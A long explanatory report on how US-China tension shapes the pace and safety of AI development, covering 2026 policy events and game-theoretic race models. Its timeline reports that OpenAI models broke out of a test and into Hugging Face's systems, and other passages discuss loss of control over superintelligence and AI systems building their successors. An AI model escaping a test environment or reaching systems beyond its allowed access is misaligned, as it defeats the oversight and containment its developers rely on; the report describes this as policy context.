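# US-China relations and the AI race: how tension affects pace and safety, and what non-specialists can contribute

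## What the question is and who the actors are

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. Both governments regard the technology as a source of wealth and military strength, and each worries about the other's progress. Since 2022 Washington has tried to hold China back with export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking machines abroad. Many researchers who study the dangers of AI think this tension makes developers move faster and take less care. This situation is usually called an AI race, in which rivals develop AI faster than they otherwise would because each fears the other will be first.

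That is a claim about causes, and half the evidence needed to check it is in China. Most people who know AI, economics or arms control cannot read Chinese or tell a powerful ministry from a weak one, and many people who can do these things have never trained a model. A second, practical question is therefore what the first group can contribute.

### The order Trump did not sign

President Donald Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026. Under the draft, developers could volunteer to show federal agencies their most powerful new models up to 90 days before release, to help find security holes early. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that some executives were already flying to the ceremony when the White House called it off, about three hours before the start. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading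 China and that he would not “get in the way of that lead” (CBS News, *Trump says he's postponing AI executive order*). On 2 June he signed a version that reduced the maximum from 90 days to 30.

Trump claims that testing would make America lose its lead, while critics of the race claim that fear of China weakened the testing. Either claim could be true without the other.

For Trump to be right, the review would have to slow American developers, Chinese developers would have to gain ground in the meantime, and that gain would have to matter more than whatever the testers found. The delay looks slight, because the programme is voluntary and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* rules out reading it as a mandatory licence. But Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge that a laboratory that joins releases its models later than one that stays out, and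 that a voluntary scheme can become compulsory.

Whether China gains from American rules is harder to say. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, points out that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up in that time. Since 2023, its developers have had to register public models and test them with thousands of "sensitive" questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable to censors. So fast progress is possible under heavy rules, though some companies waited months for approval and others gave up on generative AI. Sheehan also thinks talent, capital and compute (the processing power used to train and run models) have far more influence than policy. And tests for forbidden political speech are a poor guide to how burdensome tests for hacking ability would be.

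The critics' case depends on a different claim, that fear of China moved the decision. Ferren, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, thinks it did, but there are other possible explanations. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called that morning to argue against the order, and one source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". The Washington Times (2026) reported calls from Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk as well. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) includes claims that several chief executives could not attend. *Trump delays AI order over concerns about China race* (Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) mentions the industry's worry that slower releases would hurt profits. If Trump would have cancelled even without the fear of China, then China was only his stated reason.

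### Three races under one name

In September 2026, Trump answered another call for caution with “whoever wins AI wins” (quoted in Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). It is unclear from the phrase which race he meant.

AI companies compete for customers and talent, and some are also racing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any mental task a person can. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), China technology specialist Kyle Chan argues that this contest among American laboratories drives their enormous spending on data centres. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke go further in The Wire China (2025), arguing that the race to AGI is between US companies, which point to China when they lobby against regulation. If they are right, better relations between Washington and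 Beijing would not change the pace of AI development much.

States compete for economic and military strength. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, annotated by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), says the winner will control standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". China's counterpart is a drive to put AI to use. The technologist Alvin Wang Graylin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, describes a plan to bring AI into 70 percent of industry within four or five years and 90 percent within about ten. This race has no finish line, and Graylin's host, James Lindsay, doubted that anyone ever won the electricity race. A few weeks spent testing a model can hardly decide it, and may even help a country compete, since banks and hospitals hesitate to adopt a model that might expose them to attack.

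A third race, between states, would be for superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work. The theory is that the first country to reach AGI would have it improve itself and soon gain an advantage nobody could reverse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on such a race. Graylin rejects the theory, arguing that even an intelligent system needs data and slow physical experiments to learn anything new. But he accepts that one or two Chinese laboratories may share the American aim.

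Sixty days could plausibly matter much only in this last race, yet people use the vocabulary of all three interchangeably. The confusion has been worse since September 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An American official who now speaks of winning at superintelligence may only mean market share.

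### Who can decide what

On the American side:

- The White House issues executive orders, which direct federal agencies but cannot replace a law. Congress could pass one; in September 2026 Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found it divided and inactive.
- The Commerce Department licenses chip exports. It also tests models by agreement with laboratories. Graylin says that within days of the June order it told Anthropic to take a model offline, which would make “voluntary” a loose description.
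- The laboratories, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, decide how fast to train, how long to test and when to release. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said late in 2026 that their companies had slowed internal development, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.
- Nvidia designs the leading AI chips and lobbies over where it may sell them. Its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an outsized part in White House policy on China, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

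On the Chinese side:

- The party leadership under Xi sets national priorities. AGI was not among them when Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote.
- Ministries and agencies turn priorities into rules. The Cyberspace Administration checks models before release, more than 700 so far by Graylin's count. The State Council, China's cabinet, has been working on a general AI law with the science ministry. The commerce ministry handles retaliation in trade.
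- Local governments offer land, electricity and subsidised computing.
- Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance choose what to build and whether to publish it as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.
- The military, under the party's Central Military Commission, decides where AI enters weapons and command.

Three Western parties have narrower powers. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export the most advanced chip-printing machines, which no other company makes. The United Kingdom runs a public institute that tests frontier models. The European Union can use its AI Act to set conditions for any model sold in its market.

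Neither country acts as a unit with one plan, though much writing on the race assumes that both do. According to Graylin's history of DeepSeek, a hedge fund went into AI because Xi's limits on computer-driven trading had left it with idle chips, and officials at first scolded it for giving away such a good model. Washington is divided too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction that wanted the May order signed, and more than 60 of Trump's political allies had asked for mandatory testing.

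### The security dilemma

Political scientists have an older account of how two states can end up in a race that neither wanted. It goes like this:

1. No authority stands above the two states to protect either from the other, and neither can be sure what the other intends.
2. One takes a step for its own protection. Washington, say, blocks the sale of advanced chips to keep them out of Chinese weapons.
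3. Beijing cannot tell whether the aim is protection or to keep China weak for good. It plans for the worse case and pays for chips of its own.
4. Washington sees a rival building an independent supply, takes this as a sign of ambition, and tightens the limits.
5. Both have now spent more and trust each other less, even if each only wanted to be safe.

*US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, a commentary in the Chinese state-owned Global Times, describes almost this loop, with the US making every first move. A hawk in Washington would start the story earlier, with a Chinese move. Both sides can sincerely believe their version, which is part of the problem.

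AI may strengthen this loop. If whoever built superintelligence first could dominate everyone else, waiting to learn a rival's intentions would be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, cannot easily be counted, so two governments can look at the same facts and disagree about who is ahead.

The model also requires that both sides mainly want security, a condition its users tend to overlook. If one state wants domination, the other falls behind by holding back, and racing may be the sensible response. Much of the American argument about AI is therefore about China's aims, and knowing more about AI will not settle it. The dilemma alone also does not explain why a private company would cut its testing. Governments have to pass the pressure on to the company, through money or waived rules, or its managers have to feel it themselves.

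### The causal chain, and who can test it

In any given case, tension makes AI more dangerous only if three things happen in order. Tension must lead people with power to believe something about the rival. That belief must lead them to go faster or check less. The technology must then arrive sooner, or less safe, than it otherwise would have.

Tension is hard to measure because friendly and hostile acts can coincide. In November 2026 Xi broke decades of precedent by greeting Trump at Shenzhen airport with a hug. Days earlier, the United States had tightened its chip curbs. The Treasury and State Departments helped draft the new curbs, and their secretaries then sat beside Trump at the talks, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The warmth between the leaders did not soften Trump's view of regulation. He told the summit that he opposed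 any form of “globalist regulation”, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), or “robust regulation”, according to Business Standard. Only the first wording would leave room for strong American rules.

Beliefs about the rival also go out of date. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found most of China's influential policy advisers unconvinced that AGI was close. Samm Sacks wrote in the newspaper *Al Bayan* that by September 2026 a report linked to the Cyberspace Administration had discussed a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. At a forum in Hong Kong that December, panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with AI systems that build their own successors. One of them, the government adviser Gao Wen, still held that "Development is paramount." Interpreting the panel takes both a China specialist, to judge how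 much influence Gao has in Beijing, and someone who knows AI, to judge whether systems are already building their successors.

It is hard to tell whether officials who talk about an AI race base their decisions on a sincere belief in it. R. David Edelman, a former US cyber diplomat who spoke alongside Chan, regards race talk in Washington largely as a justification that comes after the policy, and thinks the race is more truly part of Chinese policy. However, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a report by Axios journalists that in private, too, President Biden's senior officials tied every move to beating China. Private remarks are better evidence of sincerity than public speeches, although officials who brief journalists still have an audience in mind.

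The last link is mostly technical. It depends on what testers would find in 90 days that they would miss in 30, and on whether the laboratories would have volunteered at all. It also involves China, because the harm from the delay depends on what Chinese developers could do with the time. Tension can slow one side while speeding up the other. Chan thinks export controls are slowing Chinese laboratories for now, while pushing China to build its own chip industry.

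An area specialist is someone trained in a country's language, politics and sources, in this case China's. A non-specialist has no training on China but has relevant expertise in another field, such as machine learning, economics or treaty verification. Some people have both kinds of training. Even a small piece of knowledge from training on China can be decisive. For example, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke translate a phrase from a 2024 party resolution as "AI security oversight system", but the Chinese word *anquan* covers both security and safety. Someone who reads only the English may think of spying and censorship, when the drafters may also have had accidents in mind.

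### Turning points, 2017 to November 2026

- July 2017: China's State Council publishes a national plan for AI.
- February 2019: Trump signs an order for an “American AI initiative”.
- 2021: China begins to regulate recommendation algorithms.
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- August 2023: China's rules on generative AI take effect.
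- November 2023: China and the United States both sign the declaration of the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
- May 2024: The two governments hold their first official talks on AI, in Geneva.
- November 2024: A US congressional commission calls for a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- July 2025: The United States and China each publish an AI action plan.
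- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- 21 May 2026: Trump postpones the order on AI and cybersecurity.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs a version with a shorter testing window.
- July 2026: OpenAI models break out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.
- 12 September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls on the industry to slow down.
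- September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree on an AI safety channel.
- 16 November 2026: The Commerce Department restricts remote access to advanced chips.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.

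## Formal models of rivals who race with a dangerous technology

Game theorists model a rivalry by specifying a few players, the choices open to them and how much each values every possible outcome. They then work out what the players would do if each cared only about its own result. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. For AI, the modeller takes each side's view of the other as given and works out how fast it would go and how many precautions it would take. This covers the middle step of the causal chain, where a belief about the rival leads to hurried or careless work.

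### How enmity lowers safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that later authors mostly start from. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a random capability, somewhere between 0 and a fixed maximum.
- Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins the race.
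- The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, there is a disaster, which hits every team.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely.

The letter e stands for enmity, which is how much worse a team considers a rival's safe victory than its own. At 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

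Now suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by d and picks a safety level s. To overtake it, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − d, so that is what it can expect from cutting corners. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team values that success at 1 − e. Cutting corners pays if

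s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

So the leader can afford a safety level of d/e. If it were any more careful, the second team would overtake it. As safety cannot go above 1, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. Here is what that means for a lead of 0.2:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | none |

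In the middle row, the second team would have to drop its safety level to 0.3 to overtake a leader at 0.5, and its expected payoff would then be 0.3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

No other model ties hostility to risk as directly as the one by Armstrong and colleagues. They give every team the same enmity, but only the second team's affects the leader's caution. The leader's own enmity drops out of the derivation because it would rather win than lose, whatever it thinks of its rival. If the United States is ahead, then, American caution depends on how badly China would take an American victory rather than on Washington's own fears.

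The formula also gives a quick way to think about export controls. Their defenders say that a longer lead gives American laboratories time to be careful, and in this model they are right. But controls may also make China more hostile. If they raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and Chinese enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, safety stays at 0.5. If enmity rises to 0.8 instead, safety falls to 0.375. In the model, controls improve safety only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does.

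"Enmity" is a slightly misleading word, because it covers the stakes of the race as well as the rivals' feelings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise to the model: whoever wins gives part of its enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the losers regard those donations as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, enmity falls to 0.625 of its original value. With a lead of 0.2 and a starting enmity of 1, safety rises from 0.2 to 0.32, even though the rivals' feelings toward each other haven't changed. The players in the model are firms, but two governments that dislike each other could presumably also lower the stakes by sharing what AI produces. This only works if the winner keeps its promise, and Bova and colleagues admit that the winner might by then be powerful enough to disrupt legal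 proceedings.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose when to deploy a risky technology. Hostility matters in this model too, but more as a threshold than as a gradual effect. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use the technology unless it catches up. If they are bitterly hostile, a lagging state that is capable enough may use it before catching up.

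### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues expected more hostility and more teams to raise the risk. What surprised them was that knowledge raises it too. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

| Teams know | Range 1, enmity 1 | Range 1, enmity 0.4 | Range 2, enmity 1 | Range 2, enmity 0.4 |
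|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| their own | 67% | 52% | 33% | 16% |
| everyone's | 67% | 35% | 42% | 19% |

The range is the highest capability a team can have. When the range is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as it would from the largest possible lead in capability. When it is 2, capability counts for more, so there is less to gain from dropping precautions.

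Ignorance is safest because a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether skimping on safety would win the race, whereas a team that knows it is just behind the leader can. Knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when skill counts for a lot, but safer when the teams' capabilities fall within a narrow range and enmity is low.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) revisited this question by modeling states that race to deploy a dangerous military technology. They added a measure of how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the odds of winning. Armstrong's model is as decisive as a race can be, because the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that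 states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but have more reason to cut corners when they discover they are level. Overall, public knowledge is usually less dangerous than private knowledge.

Whether better intelligence about Chinese laboratories would calm Washington therefore depends on what the analysts find. News that China is two years behind should allow more testing, but in either model, news that it has caught up would lead to less, even if the news were true and everyone interpreted it correctly. Better intelligence is worth having for other reasons, but it doesn't guarantee a slower race.

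### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In Armstrong's model everybody races and chooses only how careful to be. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) let states decide whether to race at all. They borrow two assumptions from Americans who want a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to undermine even nuclear deterrence. The other is that states understand this, act rationally and put survival above everything else. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should oppose racing.

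They think people have picked the wrong game. Critics of cooperation tend to have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint to everything else but each would race if it expected the other to. They print payoffs for the trust dilemma, and the numbers match their explanation only if the column player's payoff comes first. In the more usual order, with the row player's payoff first, the game looks like this:

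| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival holds back, a side gets a payoff of 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If its rival races, the side gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each side does best by copying the other, so there are two equilibria, and both sides prefer the one without a race.

Katzke and Futerman describe the prisoner's dilemma only in words, but changing a single payoff in their game is enough to produce one. Let a state that races alone get 12 instead of 2:

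| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| Race | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each side does better by racing, whether the rival holds back (12 instead of 10) or races (1 instead of 0). So both sides race and get 1 each, although each would have got 10 if both had held back.

The crux is therefore how good it would be to race alone and win. Advocates of an American project picture a safe lead for the democracies. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons to expect something worse:

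- War: If superintelligence would leave China defenceless, China has a reason to attack American data centres before it exists. Good security does not solve this. If spies can steal the research, China keeps up. If they cannot, an attack looks more attractive.
- Loss of control: A technology that can defeat any army is also the worst one to lose control of. And only a very sudden jump in ability would give one state such an advantage, which leaves little time to work out how to control it.
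- Power at home: Whoever controlled the system could dominate the rest of the United States too, so winning the race might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

These are arguments, and nobody has measured how likely any of the three is. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their case also assumes that states care about survival and not about dominance. A government that wants to rule the world could still put 12 in that cell. The security dilemma depends on the same assumption, and some American writing makes that assumption harder to believe. As Katzke and Futerman point out, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the Americans are playing a prisoner's dilemma.

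If the race is a trust dilemma, whether a state should hold back depends on the probability, p, that its rival will. Holding back has an expected payoff of 10p, and racing has an expected payoff of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better when p is above one in nine. On these numbers, a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race, which is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification would not have to be close to perfect. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint has a payoff of 10. If that payoff were only 3, a state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back.

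They expect a superintelligence project to be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres. They concede that this could change if developers learn to train such a system across many small sites or with much less compute.

Another of their examples shows how a state might race without wanting to. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead. It considers a decisive Chinese military advantage exactly as bad as losing control of the system, so it builds to avoid the larger risk.

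That is an enmity of 1 in Armstrong's terms. Suppose instead that Washington thought a safe Chinese victory only 40 percent as bad as a disaster, and put China's chance of losing control at the same 10 percent. Holding back would then be as bad as a 9.2 percent chance of disaster (0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4)), slightly less than the 10 percent from building, so Washington would hold back.

It would also flip if the chance of China going ahead were 9 percent instead of 20. Katzke and Futerman made up the 20 percent as an example, and a China specialist would be better placed than a game theorist to estimate the real figure. In a trust dilemma, China's choice also depends on what it expects the United States to do, so American restraint that Beijing could see might lower that chance.

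### When a pause pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called for such a ban in October 2025. This is a reason to check which assumptions the model's results depend on, though not to ignore the model.

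There are two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and four variables:

- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 (coming second costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is relative to the value of a safe win, which counts as 1. It can be greater than 1, and both states pay it whoever causes the disaster.
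- Technological uncertainty is how unsure everyone is about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence.

Each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. As in Armstrong's model, safety slows a state down.

In a simple model of two evenly matched states, a joint pause is stable only if the loss from a disaster is large enough. The model assumes that the winner takes everything, a prize worth 1, and that a state that races while the other pauses is certain to win unless disaster strikes. The risk of disaster is 15 percent whether one state races or both do. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause can expect 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is its loss from a disaster. This is less than 0.5 once C is above about 2.3, so neither state wants to break the pause. If the rival is already racing,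 though, pausing gives up the chance of winning without reducing the risk, so racing is still the best reply. Above that threshold, a joint pause and a joint race are therefore both stable.

In the full model, where victory is never quite certain, Roussel and colleagues find four "strategic worlds":

| World | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Disaster would cost so much that both states pause, whatever the other does. |
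| Preemption | Both race, even if they know it may end in ruin. This is most likely when they are nearly level. |
| Trust | Both would prefer to pause together, but each would race if it expected the other to. |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it. |

The prisoner's dilemma is one case of Preemption, and Trust is Katzke and Futerman's game. American opponents of a pause warn about Subversion. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as writing that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In the model this fear is sometimes justified, since a laggard that does not mind the risk very much will take advantage of the leader's pause. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on technology races between states, proposes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader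 shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is the right size.

Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain, as lower enmity does in Armstrong's model. Moderate uncertainty about the technology also helps, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed. A pause may therefore become harder to sustain as superintelligence comes closer, since states will presumably become surer that someone can build it.

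The 15 percent figure is the weakest part of the model. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are around 5 percent, but in data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes of that severity. Earlier surveys put the total risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 percent. Fifteen percent is a reasonable choice from that range. However, the surveys estimate the overall danger from the arrival of advanced AI, while the figure in the model should be the extra danger from racing instead of pausing. The model also assumes that a pause is perfectly safe, which makes a moratorium look better than it is.

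Roussel and colleagues also argue that the strategic space for a moratorium is growing because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, government actions and opinion polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. They rightly say that states act on perceived rather than actual harm. But the perceptions that matter in the model are those of each state's decision-makers, and an American poll doesn't measure what Xi's advisers fear.

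### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

All these models treat the race as a single decision, or nearly so, but real developers can speed up, slow down and watch what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026) models two firms that do this continuously. They wrote it after Amodei had called on the industry to pace itself, to find out whether firms that care only about profit could do so without a government forcing them.

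Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. If it goes beyond that level, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance of disaster at every moment, and the hazard can grow as the firm gets further ahead of safety research. A disaster ends both firms' profits, no matter which firm caused it.

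A firm's progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β, so both firms earn more when they advance equally. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate r.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the safety threshold. If both pace themselves forever at speed g, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) and there is no risk. For every dollar of current profit, that future is worth

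1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race forever, profits grow faster, at α − β, but disaster may end them at any time. A constant hazard λ works just like extra discounting, so racing is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing together pays at least as much as racing together when the second denominator is at least as large as the first, which means

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9. Pacing is worth 0.40 and racing 0.345, so both firms would be better off pacing. The hazard only had to be above 0.5 for that. (If the hazard grows with distance, λ stands for the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.)

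That comparison does not settle what the firms will do. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions of equilibrium:

| Hazard | With these numbers | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(α − β) | below 0.5 | Racing. Permanent pacing from a level start at the threshold is impossible. |
| from there up to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing. |
| above (1 − g)α | above 1 | Pacing, but not racing at all times. |

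The lower cutoff is the point at which both firms start to gain from pacing. The upper one is higher because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. Either way it gives up some of its own growth, but when both slow down, it also suffers less from its rival's growth. Between the cutoffs, the firms face a trust dilemma that plays out over time. Both would gain from pacing, but they may race forever, each because the other does. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, which falls in this region, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up and then races again gets a payoff of 0.340. Racing from the start gets it 0.345, a tiny difference but enough to keep it racing.

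Below the lower cutoff, the firms face no dilemma. Racing together earns them more than pacing together, because a disaster would cost them only their own future profits. The rest of the world might prefer that they pace, but no amount of trust between the firms would lead them to do so. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to others.

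Greater danger therefore leads to more restraint in this model, contrary to how people often talk about AI races. Faster safety research and more patience also favour pacing. But if the leading firm is already far beyond the safety threshold, it keeps racing, because waiting for safety research to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

The effect of rivalry is also less simple here than in Armstrong's model. The closest equivalent to enmity is β, the damage done by a rival's progress. With a constant hazard, a larger β lowers the first cutoff and leaves the second unchanged. Joint racing becomes less attractive because more of what each firm gains is at the other's expense, so pacing is possible in more cases, but racing is still possible in as many cases as before. In this model, hostility makes the outcome depend more on what the rivals expect of each other, rather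 than pushing them straight into a race.

The players are firms, and Fudenberg and Koh say only in a footnote that they think the results "might also apply to US-China AI competition". For the results to apply, governments would have to react to each other's progress as quickly as competing firms do. They would also have to see a shared disaster as the end of everything they value, while still thinking that joint progress leaves both better off, a condition that fits trade better than weapons.

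### Hidden capabilities and distrust

The model so far assumes that each firm can see the other's exact progress. In practice, laboratories use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the new model. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds up a lead before its rival can respond. The lead equals the length of the lag times 1 − g, the difference between racing speed and the agreed speed.

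With the numbers used earlier, pacing is worth 0.40 to a firm. A firm that cheated would do worse, at 0.345, if its rival noticed at once and started to race, but better, at 0.417, if the rival never noticed. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the firms can keep to an agreement only if the lag before a rival notices cheating is shorter than about 0.6, where 1 is the time a racing firm needs to advance its capability by one unit.

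This applies only at intermediate levels of danger. When the danger is low, firms will not pace themselves however open they are, and when it is high enough, they can do so even in complete secrecy. For the cases in between, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms would gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators who work inside the laboratory. It would be much harder to find an evaluator whom both an American and a Chinese laboratory would let in.

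This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge was dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information only to work out whether cutting corners will win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish each other later, so the same information also deters cheating. Openness between Washington and Beijing would probably help if they had an agreement to enforce, but could do harm if they didn't.

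More openness between rivals does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), a firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, speeding up detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and see. Stopping first becomes the better choice only when detection is faster still.

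Trust here means believing that the other side is capable of stopping at all, not that it means well. This definition also shows a gap in Katzke and Futerman's argument, since they suggest that two states could build trust merely by showing each other that they are rational. If either Washington or Beijing believes the other would never stop, an offer to pause will not help, even if that belief is false.

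Developers do sometimes say they would stop. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed. Their answers fit a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because in both everyone prefers a joint pause to a joint race. To tell the two apart, the interviewer would have had to ask whether they would still pause if they could secretly carry on.

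### Assumed numbers and single players

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories as they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes them 18 months when they race, and would take 69 under a common rule. The 18 months is an input, which Gan took from a scenario by a group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, along with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. He then adjusted the laboratories' appetite for winning until they took 18 months. He says these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

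The comparison between causes still holds. The laboratories race partly because each wants the commercial prize and partly because each bears only a share of the risk it creates. On average, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the prize's share falls to 44 percent. Gan also finds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race. The accord provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

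Better numbers would be hard to get. Armstrong's formula measures the lead and the safety level on the same scale, but nobody knows how much safety a laboratory gives up to gain a month on its rival, so a report that Chinese models are six months behind cannot be converted into a lead of 0.2. Enmity is even harder to measure, because no one has asked the Chinese leadership how it would rank an American victory against a catastrophe, and there would be little reason to trust the answer. The models are more useful for showing which facts would change the conclusion, such as whether the side that is behind fears a disaster more than losing the race.

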